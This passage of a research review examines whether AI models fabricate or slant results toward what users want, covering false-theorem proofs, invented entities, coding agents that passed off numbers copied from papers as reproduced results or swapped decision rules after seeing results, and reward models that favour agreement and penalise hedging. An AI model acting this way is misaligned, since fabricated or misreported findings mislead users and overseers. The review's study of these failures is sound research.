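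A test made up only of false statements can't distinguish better judgment from a greater readiness to answer "false". On BrokenArXiv's April 2026 statements, when the prompt allowed a disproof, the model's score rose from 40.4% to 86.9% after training, but Cheng and colleagues warn that much of this gain may come from that readiness. On BrokenArXiv's sycophancy test, its score rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which could be chance. Learning to judge claims did little, if anything, to stop the model from writing purported proofs of false ones on request.

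*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, presented at ICLR 2026, used synthetic word problems that contradict themselves. GPT-5.2 went along with 36.03% of all the problems and 70.24% of those within its competence. This seems to run against the BrokenMath result, where the rate was lower on problems the model could handle. The two findings needn't conflict. If responses to problems beyond GPT-5.2's competence never counted as sycophantic, leaving them out would reduce the number of problems but not the number of failures, and the two percentages would imply that about half the problems were within its competence. Either way, many of GPT-5.2's failures can't be explained by a lack of skill. The researchers also reduced this kind of sycophancy with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity as it runs.

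The models' self-reported confidence is less helpful. o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were typically more confident when they resisted a false theorem than when they "proved" one, as we would expect if they were partly aware of bluffing. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B were more confident in their false proofs, and GPT-OSS-120B was equally confident in both cases.

### Things that don't exist and information that isn't there

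An assistant that describes a nonexistent animal has also accepted a false premise, though nobody has argued for it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 models, most of them from 2024. They made up some names by mixing parts of real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and had language models invent others, such as names of businesses, events and products. The prompts only ask for information. They measured the false acceptance rate, which is the share of prompts that a model answers as though the thing existed.

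This is essentially the neutral version of the Valdorin request. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and the model replies that it is known for its unique collections. The reply has topical and completion fit. It is also complimentary, but descriptions of shops usually are, and the user hadn't said they hoped the shop was good.

A low false acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model declines to answer in general. Bang and colleagues asked the same 13 models short questions that Wikipedia does answer. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83.1% of them, GPT-4o 4.1% and Mistral-Nemo 1.1%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 8.7% of all the questions correctly and about 8% incorrectly, while GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and about 43% incorrectly. A model like Llama-3.1-8B could do well on invented animals just because it declines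 most questions, including those about real things.

A good test includes requests the model should fulfil. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, 64 mathematicians built the SOOHAK benchmark, which has 340 graduate and research-level problems and 99 deliberately flawed ones. Some of the flawed problems are contradictory and others have no clear answer. A model that rejected every problem would be right only on the flawed ones.

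Missing information has an advantage over false premises for studying whether fabrications favour the user. If a user asks for a proof of a false theorem, any proof the model invents will support the request. When information is missing, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the invention can support or contradict what the user seems to want. For example, a model asked whether a missing chart shows sales going up could invent a rise or a fall.

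### Asking for both sides

BrokenMath contains something close to opposed requests. Each altered problem contradicts the answer to its original, so a model that offers proofs of both has argued both sides of the same question. When DeepSeek-V3.1 could prove the original theorem, it still "proved" the contradictory version 57.3% of the time.

Its arguments thus changed sides with the request, which is consistent with directional fit. But one of the two proofs is genuine, so there is only one invented proof and no other to compare it with. The request also states the conclusion outright, which makes it a poor test for the same reason as the Valdorin request. No prompt in the experiment only hinted at what the user hoped for.

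Models tend to call a statement true even when nobody asks them to support it. In MathArena's true-or-false variant, each false statement contradicts a true one, so a consistent model would affirm exactly one of each pair, and its rates of affirming true and false statements would add up to 100%. Assuming every response gave a verdict, the rates add up to 120.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 114.3% for GLM 5.1 and 111.6% for Step 3.5 Flash. All three were biased toward calling statements true, although the prompt gave no sign that the user believed the statement or hoped it was true.

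Another experiment by Petrov and colleagues bears on whether models accept false theorems out of deference to the user. A user asked for a new theorem, the researchers replaced the model's reply with a false one from BrokenMath, and the user then asked for a proof, so the theorem looked like the model's own. If models prove false theorems to avoid contradicting the user, they should do so less often when the user never vouched for the theorem. Instead, the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. This fits conditioning better, because the conversation already contains a theorem and a request to prove it, which makes a proof the most likely continuation. But the user still asked for a proof, and a model that had learned to give people what they ask for would have supplied one regardless of who wrote the theorem.

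## Experiments in which the model is told the wanted result or who is asking

A request to analyze data leaves the answer open, unlike a request to prove a false theorem. Researchers can give a model a dataset, say which result would be welcome, and check whether its findings move toward that result. This is the closest match to Orne's experiments because the task stays the same and only the cue changes.

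A model fabricates when it reports a number that no analysis produced. It can also slant its findings without fabricating, either by running several analyses and reporting the one with the most welcome result (*p-hacking*) or by drawing a slanted conclusion from an ordinary analysis. It therefore helps to separate the *estimate*, the number an analysis returns, from the *verdict*, the claim someone bases on it.

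### Reproducing results when the data are missing

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run programs on their own. The researchers gave the agents the data and code behind 54 social science papers, with identifying details removed, and asked them to rerun the analyses and answer 221 questions about the results.

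Ten of the questions were unanswerable because the files lacked the necessary data. For example, one was about the share of American respondents who had cheated on a survey, but only the German data were available. The questions included "No Data" as a possible answer, so abstaining was easy.

Each agent went through all the questions three times under three conditions. In the first, it had only the code and data. In the second, it also had the published paper. In the third, it had the paper and an instruction to try other defensible analyses and pick the results closest to the published ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

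| Condition | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, missing data | Claude Code, all questions | Codex, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| With the paper | 63.3 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 65.4 |
| With the paper and the instruction | 70.0 | 60.0 | 94.1 | 74.1 |

Compared with giving the agents the paper alone, adding the instruction lowered Codex's accuracy on the missing-data questions from 90% to 60% but did not lower Claude Code's. Alizadeh and colleagues also describe a drop for Claude Code, from 100% to 70%, but the 100% is its score without the paper. The instruction always came with the paper, so the fair baseline for both agents is the condition with the paper alone.

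Each percentage for the missing-data questions is based on only 30 answers, so Claude Code's apparent improvement is a difference of two answers and Codex's decline is a difference of nine. Codex's decline would be hard to attribute to chance if the answers were independent. But they came from three runs of the same ten questions, so three questions that changed in every run would account for the whole decline.

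Most of the drop in Claude Code's accuracy came from giving it the paper, even without asking for matching results. This looks more like conditioning than an effort to please. When the published number is in the prompt, it is a very likely continuation of a question that asks for it. Some questions also began with phrases like "Based on Figure 5", which an agent with the paper could take as a request to look the number up. However, the standing instructions told Claude Code to answer strictly from the outputs of its own analysis.

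These wrong answers are an unusual kind of fabrication because the numbers were real. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the agents filled the gaps with values from the paper. The invented part was the implied claim that the agents had reproduced those values.

This kind of copying would go undetected on the other 211 questions. The researchers kept only results that matched the published ones when they ran the code themselves, so an agent that copied the paper would be scored as correct. This makes the improvement in Codex's overall score harder to interpret. With the instruction, the share of questions on which Codex failed to produce a result fell from 12.2% to 0.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made Codex persist through errors, but it may also have copied more.

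A second benchmark gives some reason to suspect that agents can find answers without doing the analysis. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on it when the files showed the papers' titles and authors. Without those details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

Nobody in the experiment wanted a number different from the nearest available figure, so it can't show whether the agent was influenced by what someone wanted or by that figure. Researchers could change the figures in the agent's copy of the paper, which would expose copying on every question. They could also leave the paper unchanged and tell the agent that the lead investigator expects the result not to reproduce. If the agent then admitted more often that the data were missing, that would show that the investigator's apparent wish has its own effect.

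### When the verdict moves and the estimates don't

In a second study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked newer versions of the two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested this hypothesis on the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent ran the study 20 times under each of three conditions, each time writing a plan, analysing the data and writing a conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues then coded each conclusion as supporting the hypothesis or not.

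In the default condition, the prompt gave no hint of a preferred answer. In the belief condition, it described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In the instruction condition, it instructed the agent to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

The belief had no detectable effect on the estimates or the verdicts. For both agents, the average estimate was −0.008 standard deviations in the default condition and −0.007 in the belief condition. The number of runs that found support rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

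This is only weak evidence that models ignore what users want. Orne's subjects tried to work out what the experimenter hoped for, whereas this prompt gave the agent its own opinion, with no indication that the user shared it or would welcome any particular result.

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the belief changed the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code tended to include more countries. But they compared 193 methodological choices across only 20 runs per condition, and no single shift was statistically detectable. With that many comparisons, some large differences would appear by chance.

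The explicit instruction had a much larger effect, but only on Claude Code's verdicts. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The share of its estimates that were statistically significant and in the hypothesized direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. For Codex, that share went from 23.4% to 24.7%, and supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

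When the prompt asked for more negative effects, the share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction wasn't steering Codex's analyses, because the change was in the positive effects rather than the negative ones. But steering would also produce fewer positive results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may just be chance.

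The written plans show part of how Claude Code's verdicts changed. In the default condition, 11 of its 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. When the agent was given the instruction, 8 plans did so. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the verdicts flipped because the agent avoided committing to a rule.

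Their own counts suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Under the instruction, 12 runs had no rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from the 8 runs that had one. In the default condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. The conclusions changed more than the plans did. In the default condition, 10 conclusions cited a rule set in advance, compared with only 2 under the instruction.

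In some runs the agent replaced one rule with another. In one, it introduced a new rule after seeing the results, arguing that "support" was the fairest single word because 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the right direction. In another, it acknowledged that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose a count of the coefficients over the test that its own plan required.

The agents did not need to invent any numbers, because their estimates came from programs they had run. Their verdicts did lean in the direction of the instruction, but they were openly told to produce supportive results, much as the Valdorin user openly asks for favourable studies. No agents were asked to select evidence against the hypothesis, so we can't tell whether the verdicts would follow a request in either direction equally.

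The human teams, who received no such instruction, showed a different pattern. Teams with anti-immigration views had a slightly lower average estimate than neutral teams (−0.013 compared with −0.001), but the verdicts did not differ, with 2 of 24 teams in each group declaring support.

### Opposite wishes about a known effect

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, ran something very close to an opposed-request test. They simulated monthly prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, and set the merger's true effect themselves. It eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in three other departments. By the end of the period, the average effect across all departments was about 4.2%.

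They gave the data to 14 models that could run code. In one version of the prompt, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after merging. In another, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. They ran most models 30 times on each version, and the Gemini models 15 times because of the cost. GPT-5.2 then extracted the findings from each response without being told which model or prompt had produced it.

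Among the best-performing models, estimates tended to rise when the user wanted an increase and to shrink toward zero when the user wanted none. The reductions were especially large for Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The same broad pattern appeared when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue, so it wasn't specific to health care.

The answers moved both ways while the data and the question stayed the same, which is good evidence of directional fit but not of fabrication, because the dataset contains many true answers. The merger had no effect in its first five months, so an analysis of that period would find none. A standard method that averages over every department and month gives 1.8%. The three affected departments alone show a rise of about 8.3% at the end of the period. A model could therefore satisfy either user with a true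 number by choosing which departments and months to analyze.

Part of the shift may also come from changes in how the model interpreted its estimates, not in the estimates themselves, because Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated a rise of 1.8% but dismissed it as too small or uncertain to matter, its estimate could be recorded as zero. They also left out responses that gave no clear direction, presumably including any that refused to argue for a conclusion.

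A difference in what was measured may explain why Allen and Peterson's results seem to conflict with the immigration study, in which the instruction hardly affected the estimates. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues examined every estimate the agents computed, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code in the default condition, whereas Allen and Peterson recorded only the result the model chose to report. An agent that computes 50 estimates and highlights the one the user would most welcome changes the headline result without changing the full set.

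Allen and Peterson also argue that accuracy and stability trade off, since the models that did best with the neutral prompt were often the easiest to sway. Their measure of how far a model gave way makes this harder to judge. For each department, they calculated

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate when the user wants no effect) ÷ neutral estimate

Suppose an accurate model's estimate falls from 2% to 1%, and an inaccurate model's falls from 10% to 9%. Both fall by one percentage point, but the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.1. Because the true effects are small, the formula tends to make accurate models look more compliant. The formula is also unstable for the three departments with no effect, where an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero and even a small change produces a large ratio.

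The trade-off also appeared when Allen and Peterson used a measure other than this formula. They graded each response out of 9 for its methods and findings, and the best models lost the most points under pressure, though they also had more points to lose. The safer conclusion is that high accuracy on neutral questions did not protect models from being influenced by a user's stated wish.

That matters because the study also found that newer models were more accurate but less stable. Developers have since replaced all the models it tested, and we don't know whether the trend has continued. Researchers could easily add a direct check for fabrication to the same design by comparing each number a model reports with the output of the code it ran. A reported figure that appears nowhere in the output would be invented, and researchers could then count how many such figures favour the user.

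### How openly the user asks

How a user signals the wanted result seems to matter a great deal. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Samuel Asher and colleagues, 2026), cited by Alizadeh and colleagues, found that the two agents usually behaved consistently under ordinary prompts. Their behaviour could change when the prompt presented a search through alternative analyses as a legitimate way to explore the data. This fits the immigration study, where assigning a belief had no detectable effect but a respectable-sounding instruction to select supportive results changed Claude Code's verdicts in 16 more runs out of 20.

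At least some models are more resistant to requests for outright fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models on requests ranging from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. Every major model could be used to help in some way, but the Claude models were the most resistant when the user kept asking. A user who requests fake data knows the data are fake, so the test measures willingness to help with deception rather than deception of the user. The Valdorin user, by contrast, would believe the invented studies were real.

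Still, Claude models resisted obvious requests for fraud, yet Claude Code went along with a milder request that led to a slanted verdict. This contrast is relevant to the Valdorin case, though it isn't a controlled comparison because the versions and tasks differed. It suggests that a model's high refusal rate for blatant requests is a poor predictor of how it will respond to subtler ones. Orne similarly suspected that people would resist cues that were too obvious.

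The grammatical form of a prompt can also affect sycophancy. The UK AI Security Institute wrote prompts with matching content as questions, plain statements, beliefs and convictions, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sycophancy was close to zero for questions but not for the other forms. An experiment that compares a sceptic's question with a believer's statement could therefore mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of what the user wants. Allen and Peterson avoided this problem because all three of their prompts began by stating what the user wanted to do.

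### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Agents don't always move toward the more welcome result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. In the main experiments, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

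An exciting positive finding would have helped the agents meet that goal, and they had many chances to invent one. But Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' code and the record of their model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

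In one project, the agent dropped its planned main finding after an early test found no effect. In the other, a follow-up experiment seemed to overturn the agent's negative result, which would have made the paper more interesting. The agent checked the statistics and found that an error had caused the reversal.

The negative results weren't reliable either. The reviewers rejected both papers, and one criticized the conclusion, drawn from a few failed attempts, that no approach could work. The agents had abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small tests, even though they had time and more than half of their model credits left. Some of the researchers thought settling this early for a negative result resembled *reward hacking*, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended work. On that view, an overstated negative finding could have completion fit, because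 it let the agent finish the paper.

These case studies show that a general incentive to produce impressive work doesn't always lead an agent to fabricate data. They are weaker evidence about whether fabrications favor the result a user wants, because nobody told the agents which result was wanted. They also cover just two research questions and five runs, including pilots and a check with a different model. For a closer comparison with the other experiments, researchers could give the agent the same question and add that the research team is counting on a positive answer.

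### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can also adapt to a user who has expressed no wish about the current question. Assistants with a memory feature add details from earlier conversations to the prompt, and those details could influence what the model invents. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a test of whether such histories make factual answers worse.

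The test has 500 simulated users, each with a long record of past conversations and two questions. One question can be answered only from the user's history. The other is a factual question whose answer should be the same for everyone and requires linking several facts, such as facts about two related people. Half of the questions were for developing a correction method and half were for the final evaluation.

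Sun and colleagues chose the factual questions to be as confusing as possible. They searched a large collection for questions that resembled the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. For each user, they ranked the candidates by how closely they matched any one conversation and how many different conversations they matched, then drew a question from the top 100. The results therefore show what can happen when a question resembles the user's history, but not how often memory causes errors in ordinary use.

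They tested three fairly small models with four ways of supplying the history. The table shows the percentage of factual questions each model answered correctly.

| How the model received the history | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant past conversations | 8.8 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
| Summary of the user | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Profile stressing differences from other users | 12.0 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
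| Summary built up in stages | 17.6 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

These scores are low, but the table omits results for the same models without any history, so it doesn't show how much of the failure the history caused. The correction method provides indirect evidence. It uses a detector to judge when the history is likely to interfere with a factual answer, and its strictest version then removes the history's effect on the model's internal state. This raised accuracy to 75–86% in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 58% in the other. Evidently, the models could answer many of these questions, but something about the added history was stopping them.

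The prompt may have been part of the problem. Its instruction was to answer from the user's chat history or a summary of it, but the researchers had deliberately picked factual questions that the history couldn't answer. A model that followed the instruction might reply that the history didn't contain the information. The grading counted any response without the correct answer as wrong, so this honest reply would have received the same mark as an invented answer.

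The scores also don't show whether the wrong answers matched the user. Sun and colleagues describe the errors as answers aligned with the user's history, but their main measure records only whether an answer is correct. If a user had often talked about one film director, wrongly naming that director would fit the user's history, but it would lower the score by the same amount as wrongly naming an unrelated director.

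Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more of the user's history. This is consistent with personal details pulling the answers toward the user, but a longer prompt also gives the model more irrelevant text to sort through. The models had trouble using the histories even when a question required them, answering at most half of the personal questions correctly.

A further experiment tested whether such errors could spread to people who learn from a personalized assistant. Small models played students and larger ones played teachers. The researchers first removed the questions that the students could answer without help. On the remaining questions, the students' accuracy dropped by an average of 10.5% when their teachers had access to a user's history.

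But the teachers' prompts also gave them different instructions. The ordinary teacher had to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation suitable for a beginner, while the personalized teacher had to give a concise answer based on the chat history. Short answers could leave a student worse off even if they were all correct, so personalization may not explain the whole drop.

A better control would be to have each model answer the same question with the user's own history, with another user's history of the same length, and with no history. If the other user's history led to as many errors as the user's own, the cause would be distraction. If the user's own history led to more, researchers could check whether the wrong answers contained names and details from it, and whether those details disappeared when the history changed.

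The same swap would work for the Valdorin request. Researchers could ask for studies of the supplement with the night worker's saved remarks in the prompt, then with those of someone who works days and trusts drug companies. If the model fits its inventions to the user, trials of night-shift nurses should be more common in the first set. Including a real supplement with published trials would help separate fabrication from useful personalization.

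## Whether raters and reward models prefer the wanted answer

If preference training makes fabrications suit the user, raters, or the reward models trained to imitate them, should score welcome fabrications above unwelcome ones. A general preference for complete answers wouldn't be enough to cause this, as the worked example with equal and unequal rewards showed. Most of the evidence is about related preferences, such as whether raters and reward models favor agreement over correction, confidence over hedging, or many citations over few.

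### Agreement in early preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer responses that agree with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised a response's chance of being chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

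Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the user. In their example, the user thinks the sun looks yellow from space. The bare correction is "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The sycophantic reply claims that the sun is yellow and looks white in NASA's photographs only because of special camera filters. It makes up a technical reason for what the user already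 believes.

Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

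The 95% figure is easy to misread because it compares a polished paragraph with one curt sentence. The researchers had also used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the true reply included an explanation, it won in most cases, so the bare correction seems to have lost mainly because it said so little. Likewise, an honest answer about Valdorin should do much better with raters if it explains what is known about similar supplements and how to search for trials than if it only says "there are none".

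The reward model still often failed to filter out sycophantic replies. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

### Whether the user is right

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers published in October 2026, separates the two by using a language model as a grader. The grader gives each user claim one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, unsupported and contested, then scores the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). If the response doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting, the grader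 marks it as inappropriate agreement. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

The researchers applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, which is meant to capture diverse values. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs with equal scores.

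| Dataset | More agreeable (%) | Equal (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap (points) | More agreeable response won, excluding equal pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | 52 |

The gaps also depend on what the user claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
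|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for validation is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. The results for factual claims support this, since the gap is larger for valid claims than for contested ones in all three datasets. But Chatbot Arena's largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. The table has no row for unsupported factual claims like the Valdorin user's belief, and the closest row is contested factual claims.

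*From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a dataset full of valid claims may rightly reward agreement and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded in general.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will tend to favour answers that agree with it. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, and its gap for invalid moral claims is far larger than that of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests. However, HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings carry a particular risk of encouraging fabrication, since the user rating an answer that cites the three Valdorin studies would be the one who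 hopes they exist.

A small gap in the data could have a large effect after training. Reward models usually learn on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses. A 59% win rate then implies a reward difference of about 0.36. If the taste for agreement applied equally to fabrications, ideal training would multiply the ratio of supporting to contradicting ones by exp(0.36/β). That is about 2 when β is 0.5, but more than 30 when β is 0.1. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the taste does extend to fabrications. The more agreeable responses may also have won for other reasons, such as being longer.

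Shapira and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of a growing number of samples from an instruction-tuned model. As the number grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on prompts where answers that corrected the user had scored higher.

### Automated judges and user profiles

Developers can also have a language model rate responses using a written rubric. To test whether rubrics can accidentally reward agreement, the Meta researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a second rubric that favoured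 its opposite.

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on each rubric for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that emphasized the values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of responses on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposing rubrics. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points, was in the same direction for all 20 values, and was still widening when training stopped. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences were in both directions.

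This is causal evidence that a rubric's wording can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often real rubrics do so. The effect was also small next to the 37.89% rate of inappropriate agreement under a neutral judge, so most of the inappropriate agreement would have occurred whichever rubric the researchers used.

The study's largest effect came from describing the user in the prompt, without any training. The researchers gave 14 models messages written for synthetic users and sometimes placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

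A different user's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the profile matching the user and not simply from the extra text. Sun and colleagues' test of personalized answers lacked this control. A long conversation about maths and science slightly lowered the rate, while long conversations with personal content raised it by about two points, even when they came from a different user.

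The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the messages were designed to suit these users and real memories are patchier than a written profile. The experiment also measured agreement, not whether fabrications fit the user. It can't show whether the models' sensitivity to profiles came from preference training, since conditioning on the profile could have the same effect.

### Confidence, hedging and "I don't know"

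To reward completeness, raters need only dislike gaps and doubt, and several studies suggest that they do.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from 1 to 5. Other crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), probably because refusals are easier to spot than fabrications.

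The models could have fulfilled these requests, so raters had good reason to penalize a refusal. Raters might be kinder to an assistant that correctly says there are no Valdorin studies.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more. Answers that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive.

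*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that the bias is against doubt rather than in favour of emphatic certainty. An open reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 to hedged ones such as "I think it's". In the model's human preference data, hedges were slightly more common in rejected responses (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%), but emphatic phrases were also more common in rejected responses. When people saw only the opening words of an answer, they were willing to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. An invented reference would therefore seem trustworthy when stated plainly.

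Newer reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. A hedged answer still gives the user something to use, so it differs from an abstention.

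Fein and colleagues also tested whether a user's suggestion could change the reward models' choices. They used only questions that each model got right without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model agreed with a wrong suggestion and how often it failed to agree with a right one.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion (%) | Failed to agree with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
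| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 39.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 10.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 4.1 |

The last column helps separate agreement with the user from instability. The AllenAI model almost never abandoned the right answer when the user suggested it, so its 58.3% looks like a real tendency to agree with the user. DeBERTa, an older model, abandoned the right answer 39.8% of the time even when the user suggested it, so confusion caused by the extra sentence may account for much of its 63.3%.

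These results are good evidence that some reward models favour the user's answer even when they can identify a better one. But the users stated beliefs rather than hopes, and they supplied the answer themselves. The penalty on hedging seems to be a separate bias. Fein and colleagues reduced it by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal activity, but using the same method to reduce agreement with wrong users had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

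Automated raters can exaggerate human preferences as well as copy them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic responses more than people did. These judges and trained reward models also overvalued vague responses, which should work against fabrications full of specific detail, such as the Valdorin trials.

### Citations that don't support the claim

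In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from models with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. A one-unit increase in citations on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This is only a correlation, and the cited pages were real, but it suggests that many users reward the presence of a source without checking it.

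Experts who can check sources seem to behave differently. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers who compared answers to scientific questions clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for length and content. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset with expert raters, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered the chance by 10.1 points.

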